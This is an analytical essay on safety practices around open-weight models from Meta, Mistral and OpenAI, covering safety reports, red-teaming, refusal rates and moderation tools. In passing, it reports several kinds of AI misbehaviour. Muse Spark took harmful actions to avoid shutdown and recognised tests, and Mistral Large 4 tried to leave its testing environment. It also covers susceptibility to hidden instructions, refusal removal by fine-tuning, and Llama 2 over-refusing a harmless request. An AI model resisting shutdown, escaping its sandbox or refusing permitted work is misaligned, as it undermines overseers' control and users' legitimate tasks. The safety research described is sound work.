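The first such document, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April 2026 and runs to more than 150 pages. It lists as its authors the Preparedness, Red Teaming and Alignment team of Meta Superintelligence Labs and an AI Security team, so Meta again has dedicated safety teams, less than three years after it broke up Responsible AI. Meta does not give the new teams' size, so outsiders cannot compare them with the old team.

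The chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk made the main decisions about Muse Spark's risk level. The chief AI officer also leads model development, which gives him a reason to want the models released. Legal, policy, risk and compliance staff also took part in the review. Some may have come from the departments that Meta had cut the previous October, which is one way that cuts to product reviewers could affect model safety.

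Under the framework, Meta's staff first test a model without its safeguards against a list of threat scenarios, such as a small group with modest skills carrying out complex biological work. If they can't rule out that releasing the model would substantially contribute to one of these scenarios, Meta rates the model "high risk". Meta may then release it only after adding safeguards and checking that they reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

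Muse Spark was probably "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Testers had given it questions on virology and chemical synthesis, faulty laboratory protocols to correct, and multi-step tasks such as designing DNA constructs. They also tested it on "bottlenecks", the points where real attackers usually get stuck, and compared its scores there with those of three open-weight models that the report does not name. Muse Spark scored higher than the best of the three on chemical threats (66.7 to 53.3), lower on biological threats (50.0 to 56.3), and the same on carrying out an attack (92.0). On these measures, at least one model that anyone could already download was about as worrying as Muse Spark, which Meta was keeping closed.

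With its safeguards on, Meta's system refused 98.0% of a set of hazardous biology prompts, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The comparison may favor Meta, because its staff tested the finished Meta AI system but reached the rival models through APIs, which leave out any extra filters in the rivals' own apps.

The cybersecurity rating was "moderate or lower" mainly because Muse Spark was not especially good at hacking. It solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a standard test, on a single attempt, while Anthropic had reported 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. As supporting reasons, Meta said that the model rarely helped with serious cyber misuse and that the company monitored users for such misuse.

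Muse Spark did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on some of the published tests. In one, it took harmful actions to avoid shutdown or pursue a goal 47.7% of the time, while the other two models never did. It was also easier to manipulate with instructions hidden in the material it was working on. Meta considered the risk acceptable, partly because Meta AI did not yet let the model act with that much autonomy.

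A red team from outside Meta found a handful of ways round Muse Spark's safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognising a test more often than any other model it had examined. Meta's follow-up found that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues had warned of this problem. The outside tests show that a developer can get criticism of a model and act on it without publishing any weights.

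The testers did not check what an attacker could do by maliciously fine-tuning Muse Spark, because they assumed that users would not have the weights. They did have a version without alignment training, which gives some idea of what the model can do once someone removes its refusals, but not of what someone could add by training it further on dangerous material. The assumption is reasonable for a closed model, but the results can't simply be applied to an open one.

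Meta later published *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* for a variant that reasons for longer. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), credited to the same two teams, followed in July. Version 1.1 also reached "high risk" before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Three reports on closely related models within a few months suggest ongoing safety work rather than a one-off effort for the launch.

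### The Virtue AI hires

In June 2026 Meta added to this staff by hiring the founders and employees of Virtue AI, an AI security startup. The startup's products included automated red-teaming and filters that run alongside a model, and it had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Meta did not buy the company or disclose the terms of the hiring.

The three founders are Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, according to People Matters. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. These reporting lines suggest that Meta did not just fold the group into its preparedness team. An internal memo that Axios had reported in June described keeping AI systems "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" as foundational for a company that ships AI products to billions of people.

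The arrangement lasted about four months. On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting the group go. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told her that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" and attributed this to clashing work styles. He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety, alignment and the risks of frontier models.

A clash of work styles could mean that people disagreed over how strictly to test a model before launch, or that people from a small startup disliked working in a very large company. It is also unclear how many people left, what they had built at Meta, whether the company kept any of it, and whether the founders had wanted to stay.

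Meta published the weights of its largest open model 13 days after it dismissed a group of specialists in red-teaming, which is work that outsiders can do well. Meta had promised that release in August, and nothing known about the departures connects them with it. The preparedness and security teams predated the group, and as far as anyone outside Meta can tell, losing the group put the company back roughly where it had stood in May.

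### Muse Glimmer and the return to open weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it had trained to imitate the larger Muse Spark (a method called distillation). Glimmer can run on a good personal computer. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) scored it 35 on the firm's index of model ability, compared with 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, which was still closed at the time.

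Unsloth's copy of Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, contains the safety documentation. Meta did not count Glimmer as "Frontier AI" under its framework, because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The Preparedness Team still assessed it "as a matter of prudence", but less fully.

| | Muse Spark (closed, April 2026) | Muse Glimmer (open, August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety document | Report of more than 150 pages | Model card |
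| Chemical and biological risk | Tested: "high risk" before safeguards, "moderate or lower" after | Tested: "moderate or lower" |
| Cyber risk | Tested: "moderate or lower" | Inferred from Muse Spark |
| Loss of control | Tested: "moderate or lower" | Inferred from Muse Spark |
| Malicious fine-tuning | Excluded | No test described |
| Filters and monitoring around the model | Run by Meta | Left to developers |

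Much of the difference is reasonable. A weaker model needs less testing. On the chemical and biological benchmarks, Glimmer scored about the same as two other open models of its size and lower than Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model. If more capable models are already free to download, another model like Glimmer probably adds little danger. Meta also trained Glimmer to refuse harmful requests and resist hidden instructions.

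The inferred ratings are weaker. Meta argues that Glimmer must be at or below Muse Spark's level of cyber risk because it is broadly less capable. That argument holds for the models' capabilities. But Meta had supported Muse Spark's rating with the model's refusals and with user monitoring, and it can't count on either once a model's weights are public. The malicious fine-tuning test that Tse and colleagues recommend would have addressed this, but the Glimmer card refers to the Muse Spark report for its methods, and that report did not include the test.

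Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model had hacked another company only days before Glimmer came out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre, who runs an AI safety nonprofit and counted at least three recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked companies. The Meta incident does not show that Glimmer is dangerous, but it makes an inferred rating less reassuring than a tested one.

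Meta mostly asked developers to take responsibility for the safety of what they built with the model. The model card told them to do their own safety testing, recommended that they add guardrails, and made them responsible for assessing the risks if people under 18 would use their systems. The closest it came to community oversight was asking for feedback and bug reports through the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The 2023 claim that stress-testing by outsiders made openness safer had gone much further.

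In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg made a different argument. He was mainly concerned that too few people might control advanced AI, and PPC Land counted 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power" in the essay. This argument for spreading control does not depend on outsiders reporting faults. Meta had not entirely dropped the older argument, though, as it had signed the industry's open letter in favour of open weights in July.

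Zuckerberg also promised more supervision inside Meta. According to Sources, a new independent board committee would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and audit whether releases complied. This matters because the Muse Spark decision had rested mainly with two executives, but the committee's effectiveness depends on whether it has its own technical staff or must rely on what the lab tells it.

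The larger release came two months later. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, noted that Meta promised open weights for Muse Spark 1.2 only five days after launching it closed. On 15 October, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta announced the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*, the company had given it extra safety training because people can modify an open model and run it themselves. Meta also said publicly that the model had passed release criteria from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". It is unclear how this differs from the April framework, or whether the board committee had approved the criteria.

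Meta's strongest models, called Muse Wonder, remained available only through its own services, as Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reported. By then, Meta had settled on releasing the weights of its good models while keeping its best ones closed.

### Did safety work rise when the models closed?

Meta's internal safety effort grew to some extent after it closed its best models. It named two safety teams, began testing for loss of control, published long reports that included unflattering results, and hired a group of security specialists. Most of this is what one would expect if openness had kept Meta's internal effort low.

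The prediction is less impressive than it first appears, because Meta was already doing substantial safety work when its models were open. For example, it tested Llama 3, and it published the first version of its framework in February 2025, two months before it released Llama 4. Documentation grew most visibly after Meta moved to closed models, but a developer can write more about its testing without employing more testers. The size of the increase in safety work can only be guessed without headcounts or budgets for either period.

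Several other things changed at the same time. A new division under a new chief AI officer built Muse Spark, and new leaders often set up new teams. The model was also more capable, and once Meta's staff found that it might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, the company had to build strong safeguards whether or not it released the weights. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Meta would therefore have had to publish something like the Muse Spark report even if its safety staff had not grown.

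Meta's cuts to product risk reviewers are poor evidence for or against the claim that it substituted community oversight for safety staff. The cuts began while Meta was releasing open models and continued after it had turned away from them, and automation explains them in both periods. Counting them as model safety cuts would suggest that safety effort fell just as Meta was preparing to close its models, which would appear to count against the claim.

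A better comparison is between Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Spark Open. Meta built both from the same base within about ten weeks, under the same leaders and laws, and the main difference was that it released the weights of only Muse Spark Open. If Meta were substituting outsiders' safety work for its own, it should have done less on the open version, but it says it did more. This is the most direct evidence against substitution at Meta in this period, though it rests on the company's word, and nobody outside Meta knows how much extra training it did or how easily fine-tuning undoes that training.

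Meta has made commitments that would allow a firmer answer. In the Muse Spark report, it promised to publish further reports if it released versions with a different risk profile. It also promised to fully assess, once a future deployment called for it, whether the model could help skilled groups develop new biological weapons. An open release of a stronger version seems to meet both conditions. If Meta publishes such a report on Muse Spark Open, the result to look for is what the model can do after a capable attacker has fine-tuned it, which Meta left out in April.

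## Mistral: responsibility assigned to application makers from the start

Mistral, founded in 2023 by former employees of DeepMind and Meta, released its first open model within months, with few safeguards. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that whoever built an application on the model was responsible for making it safe. Nobody has reported that Mistral cut a safety team, so the question is whether it ever built one, as Meta had before releasing open models, or left the work to outsiders from the start.

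### The release of Mistral 7B

In late September 2023 Mistral released Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, by posting a torrent link on Twitter. Torrents let users pass files directly between their own computers, so nobody can withdraw the model while even one person keeps sharing it, as 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* pointed out.

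Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled a list of 178 questions and answers, and 404 Media ran its own tests. The model gave instructions for violence, suicide and obtaining illegal drugs, and it discussed the supposed benefits of ethnic cleansing. It refused requests inconsistently, declining one question about domestic violence and suggesting a therapist, but answering another about attacking a stranger.

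Röttger objected most to Mistral's silence about safety. He said the company had either run no safety tests or kept the results to itself, and that if it meant to release an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start. He thought Mistral had a particular duty to be open because it was well funded and presented its model as an alternative to Llama 2, which Meta had designed with safety as a main aim.

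After Röttger published his findings, Mistral added a notice to the release page. The company described the version trained to follow instructions as "a quick demonstration" with no moderation mechanism, and said it looked forward to "engaging with the community" on how to make the model keep to guardrails.

This comes closer to substitution than anything Meta wrote in 2023. Meta said its own teams would fix the faults outsiders found, whereas Mistral admitted that a safeguard was missing and in the next sentence turned to the community for help with it. But "engaging with" does not specify who would do the work. The notice also appeared only after the criticism, so it is weak evidence of what Mistral was relying on when it released the model.

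### The programming-language argument

Mensch defended the decision a few days later at a technology conference. The lack of safeguards "was not a mistake", he said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), whose title uses "developers" to mean application makers. He described Mistral's models as "middleware" and compared them to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software. He thought the best way to make AI safe was to create a model that can answer anything and then instruct it on what it may answer. He therefore assigned responsibility for "the safe distribution of AI systems" to the application maker. He accepted that companies like Mistral had a duty to supply the tools application makers need to set those limits.

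The argument has much in its favour. The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use of it, just as the inventors of a programming language can't review every program written in it. The people who build an application know its risks better than the model's developer does, as François and colleagues also argued. Refusals also protect least against determined attackers, who can train them away.

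In *Mistral 7B*, the model's technical paper, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues asked their model and Meta's Llama 2 how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, which means stopping a program. Each model was running with its own developer's safety instructions. Mistral's model gave the command, while Llama 2 refused, saying that killing a process might be unethical. Without the instructions, both models answered correctly. The fault was therefore in Meta's instructions, which an application maker could rewrite, and not in the safety training inside the weights. The example supports letting application makers write their own instructions, but it doesn't show that Mistral was right to leave safety training out of the model.

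The analogy to a programming language fails because someone who wants to write malware in one has to know how, whereas a language model can supply that expertise. Defenders of open models reply that the same information is already online. 404 Media accepted that it often is, but noted that a Google search about killing a spouse brought up a domestic violence helpline first. Google had added this protective default even though a search engine is about as general a tool as a language model.

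Often there is also no separate application maker, because a person who downloads Mistral 7B and runs it at home is both the builder and the user. If that person wants to do harm, Mensch's rule makes them alone responsible for preventing it.

Application makers receive a finished model, so they can't filter its training data or decide whether the developer should release it. Mensch's comparison to programming languages is also weaker than he suggested, because the designers of many newer languages have built in protection against common memory errors instead of trusting every programmer to avoid them.

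### Who was supposed to do the work

Mensch mainly argued that application makers are responsible for safety, not that the community would provide oversight. On this view, a bank that builds a chatbot on Mistral 7B would use its own staff and money to make the chatbot safe, as a customer protecting its own product.

Mistral also cited community oversight. On its website, it described open models as "precious safeguards against the misuse of generative AI", because public institutions and companies could audit them for flaws and detect bad uses. When it announced Mistral 7B, it called "community-backed model development" the surest way to fight censorship and bias. But when Mensch had to explain why the model lacked safeguards, he pointed to the responsibility of application makers rather than to outside audits.

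When Mistral has mentioned its community since then, it has not given the community the job of keeping the models safe. When it launched the Mistral 3 family in December 2025, Mistral wrote that open models empower "the developer community", which is a claim about access. In October 2026, it thanked developers, customers and partners for their feedback on its newest model.

### Was there anything to cut?

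Mistral had very little time to build a safety team before its first release. According to Sifted, it raised €105 million four weeks after launching and days after hiring its first employees. The Mistral 7B paper has 18 authors, including Mensch. In a group that size, a safety team might be one person, who would be hard to identify from a list of names.

The way Mistral trained the model suggests that nobody was working on safety full time. Jiang and colleagues trained the instruction-following version only on public datasets from Hugging Face. Mistral's staff therefore wrote no safety examples for it, unlike Meta's staff, who wrote some for Llama 2.

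No public count of Mistral's safety staff exists for 2023 or any year since. The best later clue is *Shieldstral* (2026), the paper on a moderation classifier that Mistral released that year. It names 11 core contributors, so at least 11 people have done some safety work. They could be a permanent safety team or general researchers who spent a few months on one project. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science and one of the 18 authors from 2023, answered reporters' questions about the safety of the company's latest model. Press coverage of that model doesn't mention a head of safety. Job advertisements wouldn't settle the matter either, since they show hiring plans rather than current staff numbers.

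Mistral's small size explained why it had no safety team in 2023, but it no longer can. Investors valued the company at about $260 million when it released Mistral 7B. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, roughly 90 times its 2023 valuation.

### The tools Mistral supplied

Mensch had said that model developers should supply safety tools, and Mistral has supplied several. The earliest, published with the Mistral 7B paper in October 2023, was a short set of instructions that a builder could place at the start of every conversation. It told the model to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. With these instructions, the model refused all 175 unsafe prompts in a test by Jiang and colleagues. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell from 6.84 to 6.58. With Meta's instructions, it fell to 6.38.

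These results support Mensch's claim that a builder can instruct an unrestricted model to behave. But they come from the company's own test, and they apply only to builders who want the restrictions.

The paper also describes how to use Mistral 7B as a moderator, by asking it to classify a user's message or its own reply as acceptable or as one of several kinds of harmful content. On a balanced set of prompts, which Mistral had again chosen and labelled itself, the model accepted 95.6% of the acceptable prompts and wrongly flagged the rest. Of the prompts it accepted, 99.4% were acceptable, which means it let through about 6 in every 1,000 harmful prompts if half the set was harmful.

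In November 2024 Mistral began offering application makers, as a service, the moderation classifier it already used in its own chatbot, Le Chat. The classifier sorted text into nine categories of risk. Mistral (2024) described "system level guardrails" as critical to protecting applications. Mistral was itself the application maker for Le Chat, so under Mensch's rule it was responsible for making the chatbot safe.

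Mistral released a successor on 12 March 2026 and introduced "custom guardrails" the same day. As Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* explains, builders can now write moderation rules into their requests to Mistral's models. They set a threshold for each of 11 categories and can switch any category off. If a message breaks a rule, Mistral's system blocks it before it reaches the model. The guardrails check only what goes into the model, so a builder who also wants to check the replies has to send them to the moderation service separately.

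Shieldstral is the most flexible of these tools. A builder asks a yes-or-no question in ordinary language, such as whether a text promotes violence. The classifier compares the likelihood of "yes" and "no" to produce a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. The paper makes Mensch's old argument better than he did, noting that content suitable for a cybersecurity tool could be deeply harmful on a mental health platform. Shieldstral has three billion parameters, and in Mistral's tests it matched or beat classifiers nearly seven times its size.

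Of the 54.1 million examples Mistral used to train it, 45.2 million, or about 84%, came from text datasets that others had published. Many of those datasets contained wrong labels, so Mistral used another model to check them and removed the examples where that model's label differed from the published one. It also generated 4.4 million examples of its own to teach finer distinctions. The published datasets were community work that complemented Mistral's own effort, because its staff still had to correct, combine and extend them.

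How much protection each tool offers depends on how people run the model:

| Tool | Date | Does it cover a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions | October 2023 | Only if the user adds them |
| Moderation service | November 2024 | Only if the user sends the text to Mistral |
| Custom guardrails | March 2026 | No, they apply to requests made to Mistral |
| Shieldstral | August 2026 | Only if the user downloads and runs it too |

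SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) notes that Shieldstral is an open-weight model. Before its release, a hospital that ran a Mistral model on its own computers to keep patient data private had to send text off-site to use Mistral's dedicated moderation service. Careful application makers can now avoid this by running Shieldstral themselves, but like Meta's Llama Guard, it offers no protection against careless or malicious application makers.

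Mistral also learns more from the models it hosts than from the copies people download. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes terms that allow the company to train on user data its automated moderation has flagged. Downloaded copies send nothing back, so Mistral learns of their failures only if outsiders report them, and it needs staff to read those reports.

### Promises and published documents

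Mistral has also promised to do much more than supply tools. In *Child abuse prevention*, it joins an initiative led by the child-protection nonprofit Thorn and by All Tech Is Human. It promises to keep child sexual abuse material out of its training data, red-team its models for their ability to produce such material, add a child-safety section to its model cards and publish progress reports.

Mistral gave up part of the programming-language argument when it agreed to clean its training data. The page doesn't list how many people do this work. It still contains the placeholder "[insert Thorn resource here]", which suggests that nobody has checked the page carefully.

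At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Mistral does not appear to have published one. Its governance page for Large 3, its leading model of December 2025, offers documentation to download but shows no framework.

The company has since signed the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, according to the European Commission's list of signatories. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to an outside rule on how much effort companies put into safety. Companies that follow it write a safety framework, report to the EU's AI Office on their models, and give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money and computing power. But the chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones.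 Mistral classes Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", which implies that the chapter doesn't apply to that model.

Its successor, Mistral Large 4, probably exceeded the 10^25 training operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Mistral says it used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and the training reportedly took two months. Each chip can perform roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so the chips could have performed at most about 5 × 10^25 operations in that time. They would have passed the threshold by running at just over a fifth of their peak speed, and large training runs often achieve a higher fraction. If this rough estimate is right, Mistral should be giving the AI Office a framework and a safety report, even if the public never sees them in full.

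### The release of Large 4

Mistral released Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, far more cautiously than it had released Mistral 7B. On 6 October 2026 it opened a preview through its own API, where it could monitor use and automatically block malicious requests. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Mistral gave cybersecurity companies and state authorities separate private access to test the model's hacking abilities in more depth. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that their version had fewer safety restrictions. Mistral planned to publish the weights only when the security tests were complete, and published them on 29 October.

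CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that outside testing by governments and companies helped improve Large 4 before its release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, adds that three more weeks of training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. Unless these testers repeated their tests after that training, they examined a weaker model than the one Mistral released.

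The model needed testing. Stock told Reuters that it had tried to go beyond its testing environment, though he said the company had expected and prevented this. Mistral also claims that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in the hacking test Cybench, against 65.4% for Meta's Muse Spark, so Mistral can't point to weak hacking skills as Meta did.

Mistral argues that defenders need these abilities. Before fixing a flaw in a program, a security team often has to prove that someone could exploit it, and closed models may refuse to help. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports Mistral's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on the same exercises because they refused parts of them. A company that runs the weights on its own computers can set its own security policy. This is the programming-language argument again, and it fits best here because the users are professionals with both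 a reason and the skill to control the tool.

Mistral no longer relies on that argument alone. In 2023 Mensch wanted a model that could answer any prompt, but the company now advertises that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, which it says is the highest rate measured for any open model. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* points out that all the test results come from Mistral, which also concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. A model with a 96.6% refusal rate still fails to refuse 34 of every 1,000 malicious requests, and an attacker with a downloaded copy can keep rewording a request or train the refusals away. Stock acknowledged that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access".

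Mistral's safety documents are less detailed than its testing would suggest. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that Mistral promised at the preview to give details of its safety tests. Mistral released the weights with an announcement and a model card, but apparently no report comparable to the 150-page one Meta had published on Muse Spark. As news.at notes, Mistral doesn't say in its documents whether Large 4 counts as a systemic-risk model. The company's public statements about risk are almost all about cybersecurity, so it is unclear how thoroughly its staff tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

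### What other testers found

Nobody has yet published an independent safety test of the released Large 4, but several exist for Mistral's older models. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, asks chatbots questions about hazards such as hate speech and weapons, then grades the answers on a five-step scale. Its *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* reports a grade of "Very Good", the second-highest, on a test in French. Its *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* gives an earlier version the same grade in American English.

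The grade covers a wide range of results. In the French test's category for child sexual exploitation, for example, "Very Good" means anything from 0.1% to 13.8% unsafe answers. The result still supports Mensch's position, because the test measured the model together with a filter on its output, which is how he thought a responsible builder would use it.

The models do much worse when harmful requests are disguised. AVID, a public database of AI flaws, holds results for a January 2025 version of Mistral Small. The model passed 24 of 25 automated attempts to provoke toxic replies (AVID, 2026). But when testers disguised 60 harmful requests, it passed only 7, according to a separate entry (AVID, 2026). That is a poor result, even though the second test checks for signs of a refusal and so may count some useless answers as failures.

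The most alarming figures come from Enkrypt AI, which sells security products for AI. It tested two Mistral models that handle both images and text. In its *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025), the company claims that they were 60 times as likely as models from OpenAI and Anthropic to produce material about the sexual exploitation of children, and 40 times as likely to produce material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The AI Track's *Mistral AI Models Under Fire for Generating Harmful Content* adds that 68% of the harmful prompts succeeded.

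Enkrypt AI benefits when companies worry about this kind of risk, which is a reason to be cautious about its results but not to ignore them. The ratios are also sensitive to small changes. If a rival model fails on only one prompt in a hundred, one more failure would cut the ratio from 60 to 30. The 68% figure is more informative because it doesn't depend on how well the rivals did.

ITPro has also reported serious weaknesses against disguised requests in open-weight models from Meta, OpenAI and Google, all of which have larger safety operations than Mistral. Poor test results therefore can't show how many safety staff a developer employs.

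### Applying the test

Mistral does not meet the first condition for substitution, because nothing suggests that its internal safety effort fell. Its visible effort has grown from a paragraph of instructions in 2023 to a series of classifiers and a staged release in 2026. Without a headcount, nobody can tell whether that effort has kept pace with the company's growth.

Mistral partly meets the condition of publicly relying on outsiders. The 2023 notice and the claims about auditing count towards it, but Mensch's main argument doesn't, because it concerns the duties of application makers. The notice is also the best evidence of a link between safety cuts and reliance on outsiders, because it mentions the missing safeguard and the community together, but Mistral had no safety-team cut to explain.

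Mistral may instead have chosen not to hire safety staff because it expected others to do their work. A test designed to detect cuts can't confirm this. Another explanation is that Mistral, a new company with 18 authors on its first paper, was in a hurry. A closed start-up of the same age might have skipped safety work too. Mensch's remarks slightly favour the first explanation, because he said that leaving safeguards out was the right design, not that Mistral was still too small to add them. That view is a reason not to hire people to build safeguards. A hiring plan or budget from 2023 would show whether he acted on it.

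Mistral deserves some credit for stating its position openly and then supplying the tools Mensch had promised. It never claimed that volunteers had made Mistral 7B safe. Its position is weakest on tasks that application makers cannot do, such as filtering training data and testing for dangerous capabilities before release. Mistral has now taken on some of those tasks, at least for child safety and cybersecurity, but it has not said how many people it employs to do them.

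## OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma: open releases with internal testing

OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, and both already had safety departments when they released the open models gpt-oss and Gemma. If outside safety work complements internal work anywhere, it should be at companies like these. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's staff trained a version of it to be as dangerous as they could make it. On release day, the company offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new faults. Google has published much less about how it tested Gemma.

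### Training a model for harm in order to test it

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Developers of earlier open models had often judged the danger by how frequently the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that this tests only the version the developer releases, whereas a determined attacker will change it first. (All five work at OpenAI.)

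In one of OpenAI's biology tests, for example, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer long questions about how to create a biological threat. After OpenAI's staff trained the refusals away, the model scored above the rough baseline of 20% for human experts, a capability that testing only the released version would not have shown.

The staff imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They imitated this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods. They first trained the larger model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it noticeably less capable, and then trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework also covers AI systems that improve themselves, but the staff left this out because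 they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and extra training was unlikely to change that.

OpenAI tested whether the retrained model reached the "High" level in its framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Staff compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below that level. They also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three Chinese open-weight models, to see whether the release would give attackers much that they couldn't already download.

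### What OpenAI found

The retrained model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by one point. It fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It generally did better than the Chinese models, though often only slightly. Without the extra training, gpt-oss scored close to at least one of them on most of the tests.

The extra training barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. It remained below o3, and no model completed an attack on a simulated network unaided. Wallace and colleagues attributed this mostly to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either field.

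OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Tse and colleagues rate such filtering highly, yet gpt-oss performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. Halving some datasets is much milder than removing a subject, so the result doesn't refute Tse and colleagues. It does mean that work only insiders can do, such as filtering training data, can have little visible effect.

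The staff acknowledged that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that they had not tried training the model on the documents they had filtered out. A better-equipped attacker might therefore get more capability from gpt-oss than they did. But OpenAI did not retrain the Chinese models, so attackers could probably get more from those too.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models also changed during testing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), staff first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, and an outside assessment found the retrained gpt-oss generally ahead. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the testing. OpenAI concluded, largely because of those two models, that gpt-oss would not significantly add to what attackers could already get.

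In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call this standard a moving target. The criticism is fair, and Wallace and colleagues themselves raise a similar concern that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one looking like a large step. Even so, OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing, and according to Petropoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes Qwen, published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

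### Reviewers before the release

OpenAI showed its method to three outside reviewers before publishing the weights. They were METR, which measures what AI models can do; SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks; and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies AI hacking. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training, and had an hour to question the staff.

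The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as highly urgent. It made some substantial changes, such as adding training data on finding faults in laboratory protocols and a new test of that skill, using protocols that were not available online. It declined an urgent request to drop an older protocol test from its risk thresholds, because it thought this would leave a major gap. It also declined to estimate what an attacker could do by combining an open model with closed ones, saying that closed models already answered nearly all of the test questions.

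SecureBio reviewed the method and tested the retrained model. This outside work was especially useful because it came early enough to affect the release decision. But OpenAI chose the reviewers and decided which advice to take. Petropoulos and colleagues write that the company made the decision "without external oversight", which is right in the sense that none of the reviewers could have stopped the release.

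### How the open model compared with a closed one

OpenAI had made refusal-free versions of closed models for testing before gpt-oss. Releasing the model openly changed how much weight the company gave to comparisons with other developers' models. OpenAI also ran its ordinary safety tests on gpt-oss, including tests against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and published the scores beside those of o4-mini.

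| Share of attempts handled safely | gpt-oss-120b (open) | o4-mini (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Realistic conversations, threats and harassment | 83.2% | 69.5% |
| Keeping the operator's instructions secret | 83.2% | 99.3% |
| Resisting users who try to override those instructions | 78.0% | 91.7% |

OpenAI's open model refused harmful requests about as well as the closed one, and sometimes better. It was clearly worse at following the instructions of the business running it when a user tried to get around them. OpenAI wrote that it did not know why, and that developers could fine-tune the models to make them more robust.

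OpenAI came closest to leaving its own work to others when it released the model with a known weakness and pointed to people who could repair it. It also told businesses that they might need extra safeguards to match the protection built into its closed products. In both cases, OpenAI was assigning responsibility to downstream users rather than citing community oversight.

### The red-teaming challenge

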